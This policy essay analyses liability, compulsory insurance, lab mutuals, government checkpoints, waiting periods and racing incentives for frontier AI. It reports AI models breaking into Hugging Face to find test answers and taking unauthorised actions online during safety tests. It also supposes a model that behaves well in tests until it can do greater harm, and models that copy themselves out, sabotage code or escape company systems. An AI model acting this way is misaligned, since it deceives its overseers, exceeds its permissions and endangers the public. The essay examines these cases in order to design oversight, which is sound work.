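Weil's remedy depends on near misses happening before the catastrophe, and there is some evidence that they do. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts how the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had been looking for the answers to a test. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. None of that summer's breakouts did substantial harm, so at least some dangerous failures appear before a catastrophe.

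They may not lead to lawsuits, however, because a near miss that hurts nobody gives nobody a claim.

Other catastrophes might come without warning. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen could succeed on the first attempt. If a model with dangerous goals had learned that misbehaving would get it shut down, it might behave well in every test and small job until it had the chance to do harm on a much larger scale.

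The same precautions must also reduce the risk of both near misses and catastrophes. Suppose a developer could pay the full $100 billion, and waiting would halve the chance of a near miss and the chance of a catastrophe. The developer would save $500 million in expected damages by waiting, equal to the reduction in the expected loss from catastrophe. It would save the same amount if waiting halved only the chance of a near miss, even though a catastrophe would be as likely as before. If waiting halved only the chance of a catastrophe, the developer would save nothing in expected damages.

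Weil would therefore award larger damages where preventing the near miss would also have reduced the larger risk. This is the right principle, but safety researchers often disagree about which small failures are early versions of large ones. The case for near-miss damages is strongest for cases such as an agent breaking into computer systems, where the large disaster could plausibly be the small one repeated many times.

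### How insurance puts a price on a distant risk

Insurance could make a developer pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer will charge a premium for covering a disaster, and it should charge more to a developer that takes more risk. The law would have to make insurance compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against damages that it would escape by going bankrupt.

Suppose the developer with $50 billion had to buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly the loss it expected. The premium would be $200 million if the developer released now (1% of $20 billion) and $80 million if it waited (0.4%). Waiting would save $120 million in premiums, in addition to the $300 million that the developer saves on its own account. The total saving of $420 million would still be too small to make the developer wait.

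If $20 billion is the limit, insurance can't close the gap for the largest harms, although it could still change the outcome of closer decisions. Insurance makes more difference to a small company. For a developer with only $5 billion, the same policy would raise the saving from $30 million to $150 million.

These savings exist only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it charged both the same premium, waiting would save the developer nothing on the insured part of the loss. An accident costing $15 billion would then cost the developer only its deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays). Insurance would have made the developer less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. This is the main argument against relying on insurance to make companies safer.

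Insurers can protect themselves by setting a large deductible, inspecting the developer's safety work, and refusing to pay if the developer breaks the terms of the policy. They can also refuse to cover a model until it passes a test. If the law forbids developers to operate without insurance, that refusal stops the release, and the insurer is in effect running a private checkpoint.

Smaller versions of this already exist. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, insures AI agents only if they meet its safety standard, and outside testers check them every quarter. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil prefers insurers to auditors that developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. He points to American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting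 pedestrians.

But an insurer cares only about harm it will have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a California group that had suggested insurance as a way to make companies bear the costs they impose on others. In the earlier formula, an insurer prices only the share q of the harm that the developer would legally owe, so compulsory insurance does not raise a low q.

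### When insurers make companies safer

Trout compared the tools insurers have to change companies' behavior with the reasons companies take too little care. Insurers add least to safety when the victims are customers who can take their business elsewhere, as when a chatbot makes frequent mistakes. They could add most for rare disasters that harm people who aren't customers. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

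Limited assets are not the only reason developers neglect such disasters. Founders may also be overconfident, and managers may expect to leave before a disaster happens. Insurers should be better at thinking about rare losses, partly because regulators require them to. European rules, for instance, require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over the next year.

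Trout recommends a narrow mandate covering only catastrophes, with one specialized insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). A single insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to win business, and it could pay for safety research without rivals getting the benefit for free. The mandate would also bar developers from relying entirely on captives, insurance companies they own themselves. A captive that doesn't pass the risk on to other insurers leaves the developer bearing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives.

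AIUC didn't fund the research, but its business would benefit from an insurance mandate. The argument is mostly theoretical, and cyber insurance is a counterexample. Allen summarizes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped finance criminals by paying customers' ransoms. Allen blames a lack of good data and of reliable ways to check customers' security. Frontier AI has the same problems, so a mandate could easily fail in the same way if insurers can't access the labs' models and records.

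### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the most encouraging example, and also the one people most often cite. When private insurers wouldn't cover American nuclear plants on their own, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The system has three main parts:

- Plant operators must buy as much private liability insurance as they can get. Reddy describes how this led insurers to form a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends engineers to look for hazards.
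- If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Congress added this layer in 1975.
- Liability stops at the total of the two, now roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any losses above that.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes and would have to carry insurance, but the law would cap their liability. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model.

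The cap makes it easier to find insurers, but it also makes every developer judgment-proof by law. With liability capped at $16 billion, waiting would save the developer in the example only $96 million, less than a third of what it would save with its whole $50 billion at risk. A cap might be worth accepting in return for strict liability and close inspection, but it doesn't help deter the largest disasters.

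It is also hard to say how much the insurance improved safety. Reddy argues that the shared payments gave operators a reason to watch one another, and that this is partly why they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. But the timing suggests that the payments weren't enough. Congress introduced them four years before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators founded the institute only after that accident. Trout thinks this is because the payments were due only after a disaster, whereas an ordinary premium is due every year.

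After Three Mile Island, the industry also set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. An operator must belong to the institute to buy a policy, and the institute's inspections affect the price. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation. But it was backed by a government checkpoint, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's license. The institute once forced out a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the commission.

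Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests adapting the shared payments to AI, with the other frontier labs covering whatever a bankrupt lab couldn't pay. Victims would receive more, but the lab that caused the disaster would still lose only what it had. The scheme would change that lab's decision to release only if its rivals, worried about the bill, found a way to restrain it.

Allen points out that a nuclear accident happens in one place, at one of about a hundred reactors under one regulator, while a fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a stronger objection to insuring all those businesses than to insuring the few companies that make the models. But with so few companies, each would have to contribute much more to a shared fund. A $30 billion fund would require $300 million from each member if there were a hundred, and $5 billion from each if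 there were six.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

For now, developers can't buy anything close to $20 billion of cover for AI risks. Allen cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million, which is 0.3% of the harm in the example. Specialist AI insurers typically offer no more than $25 million to $50 million. Anthropic paid its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

In 2026, more than 60 ordinary insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

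Allen gives several reasons for the retreat. A typical AI loss is hard to estimate because past ones range from a few hundred dollars, for an airline chatbot's mistake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. Insurers can't easily see how customers use AI, and they can't properly examine the most dangerous models because the labs restrict access to them. Insurers also usually rely on losses being mostly independent, as when a fire damages one customer's property but not the others'. A fault in a model that thousands of customers use would produce thousands of claims at once.

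Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, are more optimistic. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop. They may well be right about everyday losses, but catastrophes are much harder to insure because the possible losses are so large and insurers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

Governments could help with both problems. An AI Frontiers article in August described how the US Treasury's terrorism insurance program sends insurers a detailed scenario each year and asks them to estimate their losses. The same could be done for AI before any disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) discusses raising money from investors as well as insurers, through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest in normal years but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Allen would have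 the government pay for the very largest losses, but only after the developers and the rest of the industry had paid a substantial share. Otherwise a public guarantee would bring back the moral hazard that the premiums were supposed to remove.

Allen warns that businesses may treat an activity they can't insure as almost forbidden. So far, this affects the companies that use AI more than the labs that build it, since no law requires the labs to carry catastrophe insurance. If Congress required $20 billion of coverage, the labs probably couldn't buy it, and the mandate would work as a ban. It would stop safe models along with dangerous ones, and a developer couldn't get past it by making its model safer, though some supporters of a slowdown might still welcome it.

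### A mutual owned by the labs

If outside insurers won't take the risk, the labs could insure one another through a mutual. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites an early example, the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

Ten days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, the same three writers proposed a mutual for frontier AI in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The paper presents this as an improvement on the courts, where most cases end in lawyer-drafted settlements without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

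The mutual could solve some of the insurers' problems. Its members understand frontier models better than any outside insurer, and each member has a direct reason to object if another is careless, because all of them would help pay for the damage. The mutual could also start offering cover before a disaster supplied the data that ordinary insurers want.

A mutual insurer wouldn't solve the shortage of money, though. Its funds come from its members, so unless it can pass some of the risk to outside insurers or investors, it can pay only what the labs together can afford. With so few members, one very large claim could use up its funds. The labs also use similar methods, so a weakness in one company's models may exist in the others', and several claims could arrive at once.

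When nuclear operators founded their institute, most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes fairly freely. AI labs compete, so a lab that opens its incident records to the mutual may show its rivals how its next model works. Those rivals would also have a commercial reason to find the model unsafe. Or the members might go easy on one another, each hoping for the same treatment when its own model is reviewed.

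A mutual that set limits on its members' releases would also raise the antitrust question that Sacks and Amodei argued over in September. Trout answers that a government mandate could protect the labs' cooperation on safety from antitrust law. A mandate would also give the mutual real power to slow labs down, because without one, a lab that disliked the mutual's conditions could leave and release its model uninsured.

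## How a checkpoint delays a model, step by step

A government can hold a model back directly with a checkpoint, without relying on insurers. The checkpoint binds even a developer that expects to pay for none of the harm its model causes.

The developer could still break the law, so penalties matter here too. A $1 million fine wouldn't stop a release worth $500 million. The law would need much larger fines, or a court that can order the developer to stop.

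### Tests, approvals and waiting periods

How long a checkpoint delays a model depends on what must happen before the developer may proceed. If the law requires only that outside experts test the model and report their findings, the developer decides how to respond, and the required delay lasts only as long as the test. The developer may choose to wait longer after a bad report, partly because a jury might later read it. The United States has voluntary tests of this kind. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to provide models for government testing. An executive order in June set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

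Under an approval rule, a model stays unreleased by default until an agency approves it, as with a new airliner or medicine. The developer may have to wait for a test, fix any problems the testers find, and then repeat the test. Unless the law sets a limit, this can go on indefinitely.

A fixed waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge the model. The developer knows the end date in advance and can't shorten the wait by arguing with the testers. But a harmless model is delayed as long as a dangerous one, and a dangerous model is no safer at the end unless someone has used the time to fix it or prepare for it.

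### Licensing and approval proposals before 2026

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) set out the main options in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted governments to develop safety standards and to make developers register and report on their work. To enforce the standards, a government could rely on companies to certify themselves, or give a supervisory authority the power to penalise them. The strictest option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, or perhaps even to develop one. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only if weaker methods looked inadequate. They mentioned a possible trigger of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the figure that the Future of Life Institute later used in its ARCH Act.

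*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) outlines an approval scheme for the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. In medicine, approval depends on experiments with the product. An AI regulator could run such experiments before deployment but not before training, when the product doesn't exist yet. Salvador also warns that it would be hard to specify when a model is ready for deployment, test models reliably, and filter out safe models early so they don't go through the whole process.

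### What a law has to specify

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed proposals eight days apart. OpenAI's was a blueprint for a federal law, which Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined provision by provision. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI would make government testing compulsory but would not let the testers block a release. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

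Either plan needs a trigger to determine which models must be tested. Computing power is easy to count and can be estimated before training starts. Capability is closer to what people fear, but a model has to be tested to find out whether it meets a capability threshold. Revenue and spending thresholds spare small companies but don't measure danger. Anthropic's (2026) framework combines computing and financial thresholds. It would cover a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. OpenAI would test "the most capable" models but doesn't give a numerical threshold.

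The developer must then provide safety information. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model they release, and an overall risk assessment at least every six months.

An independent evaluator would check this work. It would have access to the unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models, and would publish its own view of the risks. To keep companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. OpenAI would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, run the main test.

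Khan notes that governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine. With roughly five frontier developers, the government could examine the models itself, perhaps sooner than it could build a private industry of assessors. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes a similar view. It would let the government gradually hand testing over to approved private firms, while always keeping the power to act if they fail.

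Neither company says exactly what counts as passing. For Anthropic, a model fails if the assessment finds that it poses a "significant risk" of catastrophe even with its safeguards. Competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show a significant risk. OpenAI relies on the term "severe risk" but, as Khan complains, never defines it.

The two plans differ sharply on who decides. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer decides after publishing the findings and its response to them. Anthropic offers legislators several options. An agency could step in if a developer skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.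 One option would limit the agency to those grounds, so it couldn't block a model just because its officials thought the evaluator was too lenient.

Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of plane until the government has certified it. The framework doesn't require an agency to approve each model before release, so a model would normally be released unless the agency found a violation and acted on it.

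### What happens when the deadline passes

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to finish each test within a period set by law. If it ran out of time, staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 45 days, and CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days to test a model. Five developers submit models on the same day. The teams finish two models on day 30, two more on day 60 and the last on day 90. Three of the five developers can release on day 45 without a completed test. If the law instead made them wait for a result, two would wait 60 days and one 90, even if all three models were harmless.

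Khan calls the deadline rule the crux of the blueprint, because the checkpoint is weakest when the testers are busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks hiring experts, whom the labs can pay far more, and building secure facilities for classified work would be bigger problems than computers. One remedy would be to give the testers a limited extension instead of granting automatic permission at the deadline. With 30 extra days in the example, only one model would be released without a completed test.

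As Khan acknowledges, OpenAI's approach has the advantage that no official can suppress a model out of caution or political dislike. Khan thinks publicity and later liability may be enough to make developers act responsibly when it comes to most harms. They are much less convincing as safeguards against catastrophes, since neither can undo a release that the testers warned against.

### How a developer could appeal

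Anthropic suggests that an agency might have to persuade a court before it can block anything. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option would let the agency act first and give the developer a fast appeal.

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that in June, Amazon told officials about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model that could expose its hacking abilities. The government imposed export controls and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and its Mythos models, and the company took them offline. The United States had blocked a frontier model before it had built a checkpoint. No law had settled in advance what evidence officials needed, who should decide or how Anthropic could object, though the officials may have been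 right about the danger.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

At a checkpoint before training, an agency can examine only a plan. It can ask how much computing power the developer will use, what the developer's previous model could do, and how well it protects its weights from theft. That is enough to catch a company whose security is too weak for the model it wants to build. Stopping at this point also costs the developer least, because it hasn't yet paid for the training run. But the agency can't catch a dangerous ability that nobody predicted.

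After training, testers can examine the model itself. At a checkpoint before internal use, they might catch a model that could do harm even without customers, by sabotaging its developer's code, breaking out of the company's systems, or speeding up work on its successor beyond what people can supervise.

Internal use is hard to police, however, because outsiders can't easily see when it starts, whereas a release is public. A company's engineers may begin by giving a partly trained model a few small pieces of real work. An inspector would need access to the company's records, and probably to its staff. Testing can also be dangerous, as the break-ins during safety tests in 2026 showed, so a checkpoint before internal use must allow tests and require secure places to run them.

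The last chance to delay the model comes just before release. Testers can then try the finished product with the same safeguards it will have at release, and look for ways a criminal might get around them. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, this is also the last chance to prevent copies from spreading. By then, though, the developer may have used the model internally for months, and someone may already have stolen it.

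Much legislation still focuses on release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A checkpoint that applied only to deployment in this sense would not cover a company's own use of a model to build the next one.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios that release is a bad time for the main safety check. A company about to launch a product has a strong commercial reason to press the testers to hurry. Toner would rather have someone regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter.

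Quarterly assessments would cover internal models and ease some of the pressure on testers, but they wouldn't necessarily delay any model. If models finish training at random times during the quarter, the average model would be about 45 days old at its first assessment, and the developer could have been using it the whole time. Toner's proposal would work better alongside a rule about internal use than in place of one.

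### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei had concentrated on release. By November he wanted the law to reach training and internal use as well. Amodei set out five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
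- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models. They could block both releases and internal training, as Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. They would have access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors.
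- **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- **Pacing.** A developer could not train or release a model above set levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in Amodei's words, which Ortutay (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

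The speed limit targets what Amodei calls recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. He says this covers a wide range of work. Anthropic has used models for years to do mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and that successor might do the same. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this, and that no company should allow it. A waiting period doesn't require anyone to decide exactly where ordinary assistance ends and dangerous self-improvement begins.

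Someone would still have to decide which models count as "significantly" more capable. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a developer could advance in many small steps and never trigger the wait. It would be safer to compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

The pacing principle is harder to apply. An agency can measure capability in several ways, including OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But there is no common unit for deciding whether safety has improved by a "corresponding" amount. Unless the law defined one, the agency would have to rely heavily on its own judgment.

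### Anthropic's own 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun its own, much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. The company calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it.

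The exception for safety work is sensible because safety teams need time with a model to find its faults, but it makes the rule harder to check. A model used to search for security holes in the company's training software might also turn up ways to speed it up, and someone would have to decide whether engineers could use them before the 14 days were up.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the trial is far too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there will be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would add up to a delay of only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. By the same calculation, Amodei's proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should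 stop anyway, whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. It is therefore trying delays before training, internal use and release, but it can end any of them whenever it likes.

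### How much a wait slows development

Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to develop, so that a developer produces about three a year. If all work on the next generation stops during a waiting period of *w* days, each generation takes 120 + *w* days, and the number of generations per year falls by

w ÷ (120 + w)

A 14-day wait cuts it by about 10% (14 ÷ 134), and a 90-day wait by about 43% (90 ÷ 210).

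These figures are upper limits, because the rule restricts only what the new model may do. Staff could still design experiments, collect data and use the previous model. Suppose they work 70% as fast with the previous model as they would with the new one. During a 90-day wait, they would do 63 days' worth of work and lose 27 days. The table shows both cases, with invented figures for the length of a generation and the speed of work.

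| Waiting period | Generations per year if work stops | Reduction if work stops | Reduction if work continues at 70% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – | – |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 10% | 3% |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 33% | 13% |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 43% | 18% |

Nobody outside the labs knows the right speed to put in the last column. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Going back to year-old models might therefore cut Anthropic's pace by up to half. Going back one generation should slow it less, so 70% of its usual pace is not an absurd guess, but the true figure could easily be 60% or 90%.

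The wait would slow developers more if AI took over more of the research, because they would have to keep working with the previous model. A 90-day wait would set them back only nine days if they worked 90% as fast with that model as with the new one, but 45 days if they worked half as fast.

A waiting period would also slow development more if generations were shorter. If a generation took only 30 days, a developer could produce about twelve a year. A 90-day wait would reduce that to about three if each model had to help build the next. The developer could avoid some of this delay by using older models, but these would soon be two or more generations out of date. This is the best argument for using a waiting period to slow runaway self-improvement, because the wait delays development relatively little while progress is slow and AI's help is modest, and more as AI begins to build its own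 successors.

The effect of an approval rule is less predictable. If a test takes 30 days and a developer passes the first time, it loses at most 30 days. If it fails, spends 60 days on repairs and then passes a second 30-day test, it loses 120 days, the length of a generation in this example. A test before release might not slow the next generation at all, because the developer could use the new model internally during testing.

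### What tests miss and thresholds leave out

A test can more easily show that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. Testers have limited time and try only some methods, and a user may find a better one a month after release. Officials learned of the weakness Amazon reported in Fable's safeguards only after Anthropic had released the model.

The model that passes may also differ from the one people use, because developers update their models often and connect them to new tools. OpenAI would set a threshold for when a new version needs another test. If the threshold is too low, testers will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, an important change may go untested.

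Khan finds no agreed way to measure two dangers central to OpenAI's plan, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement. A law could require tests for them anyway, but the first few years would be partly a research project. Writing definitions can also take a long time. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, and Khan notes that four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

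Thresholds based on computing power go out of date as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below Anthropic's proposed threshold. Anthropic expects something like this, and suggests that an agency review the criteria at least once a year and perhaps move to a threshold based on capability.

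The framework's financial test would also exempt a newcomer that spends $900 million a year on research and earns very little, however much computing power it used and however dangerous its model was. Removing the test would close this gap, but it would also bring in smaller companies and university projects that pass the computing threshold, giving the testers more work.

### Legal challenges to approval rules

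An American agency can block a model only if a law gives it the power, and the Supreme Court has made vague grants of power risky. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides certain questions of great economic importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress would therefore need to state plainly whether an agency may stop training as well as release, and whether it may change the thresholds or lengthen a waiting period.

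Even under a clear law, the agency couldn't change its rules quickly. Khan points to the Administrative Procedure Act, under which agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons for their decisions. This process protects companies from arbitrary changes and gives the public a say, but it can take longer than a generation of models lasts. Congress could reduce the problem by setting a range in the law, such as a wait of 60 to 180 days, and letting the agency choose within it.

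Developers could also invoke the First Amendment, arguing that a model is speech and that compulsory approval is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly and must go to court to stop a film, so that the cinema owner doesn't have to sue for permission to show it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption software. The appeals court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it has little force as precedent.

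Neither case settles whether a model's weights count as speech. A government would have a good reply to the claim that they do, since a model also does things the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as breaking into computers. Rules about training and internal use should be easier to defend than rules about release, because they restrict what a company does with its own machines before it publishes anything. A fixed waiting period on internal use may be the easiest to defend, because no official has to judge what the model might output.

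Anthropic's suggestion that an agency should have to sue before blocking a model fits *Freedman* fairly well. It would make the checkpoint more likely to survive a legal challenge but slower in an emergency, unless the law also let the agency block the model while the judge decided. A developer could also benefit from a slow court if it persuaded a judge to suspend an approval rule while the case was pending. During a one-year lawsuit, it could train three generations of models, at 120 days each.

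American courts have had little chance to consider any of this for frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills made little progress, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

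## What each tool does when developers are racing

In the release-or-wait formula, the developer's gain from releasing early was a fixed sum. In a race, that gain depends on what rivals do, and they face the same choice. Vanderpool (2026) reports that a July 2026 statement by employees of several leading labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

In a hypothetical race, two labs have each finished a model and must decide whether to release it now or wait. If only one releases, it gains $500 million and the other loses $500 million. If both release or both wait, neither gains a lead. A lab that releases now also expects to pay L in extra damages because it didn't wait. The table shows each lab's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

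| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −500, B: 500 − L |
| **Lab A releases** | A: 500 − L, B: −500 | A: −L, B: −L |

Whatever B does, Lab A does better by releasing if L is below $500 million and by waiting if L is above it. If B waits, A gets $500 million minus L by releasing and nothing by waiting. If B releases, A loses L by releasing and $500 million by waiting. The same is true for B.

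Suppose L is $300 million, as it was for the developer with $50 billion to pay damages. Both labs release and each loses $300 million, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports Sacks's argument that the labs don't need the government's permission to slow down. That is true of each lab on its own, but a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reason not to go first.

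If a law makes both labs wait, the only possible outcome is the top left cell of the table. Neither lab can then pull ahead while the other waits, even if L is zero because courts never make anyone pay.

Liability makes a lab wait only if releasing early would cost it more than the lead is worth, and even full compensation may not be enough. In the earlier example, waiting prevented $600 million of expected harm, so a lab that expected to pay for all of it would have an L of $600 million. If the lead were worth $5 billion, both labs would still release early. Society would get little in return, because in this game the winner's $5 billion comes entirely from its rival.

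The binding wait has a weakness too, because a lab might cheat. It can't release a model secretly, but it might secretly use one to build the next. Suppose that would bring a lead worth the same $500 million and the fine for cheating is $1 billion. With L at $300 million, officials would need a better than 20% chance of catching the lab to deter it. With L at zero, they would need a better than 50% chance. Amodei's embedded evaluators could raise the chance of catching a lab. Karpf (2026) doubts that they would work without government power behind them, and points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model are in the banks only because the government requires it.

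### When the labs aren't identical

Real labs expect to pay different amounts for the same disaster. Suppose Lab A could pay the full $100 billion, which makes its L $600 million, while Lab B has only $5 billion, which makes its L $30 million. A waits and loses $500 million, while B releases and gains a net $470 million. Liability has slowed the lab that could compensate victims and shifted its business to the one that couldn't. The compulsory insurance in the earlier example would raise B's L to $150 million, which is still too little to make B wait.

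A lab that is falling behind may be even harder to deter. If its investors expect it to close unless it takes the lead, a ruinous lawsuit adds little to the loss they already face, so they may prefer to gamble on a risky release. A binding wait would apply to this lab as well, though the lab would also have the strongest reason to cheat.

Under negligence, L can also depend on what the other lab does, because courts look at industry custom. Suppose a lab that releases early expects to pay an extra $600 million if its rival waits, but only $100 million if its rival also releases early. Each lab then does best by copying the other, so both waiting and both releasing early are stable outcomes. A temporary checkpoint might move the labs from releasing early to waiting, if the habit of waiting outlasted the law.

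The game is too pessimistic in one way, because labs race more than once. With L at $300 million, a lab that broke a joint slowdown would gain $200 million in that round. If its rival then stopped waiting for good, both would lose $300 million in every later round. Keeping the slowdown is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a 40% chance of leading to another. But this requires that a lab can see whether its rival has waited and expects the race to continue. A lab that thinks the next model will settle the race has little reason to fear retaliation.

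A lab that waits alone may also lose less than $500 million, because caution can attract customers and staff. If a good reputation were worth $250 million to a lab that waited, an L of $300 million would be enough to make it wait. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model suggests that some restraint is possible without a law. Still, Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom very real, and he wants legislation.

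### How a common wait affects the leader

A wait that applies to everyone can still favor some labs over others. Suppose Lab A finishes a model 60 days before Lab B finishes an equally good one. If each must wait 90 days before using its model, A can start on day 90 and B on day 150, so A keeps its 60-day lead. If only the first lab to reach a new level has to wait, B can start on day 60, 30 days before A.

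Amodei has supported something closer to the second rule. In the post that The Code archived, he favored slowing the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up, and said this would hurt the frontier labs' business. In September, however, he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Those claims are hard to reconcile unless he had different rules in mind, because a leader can keep its advantage if everyone waits but probably not if its followers are exempt.

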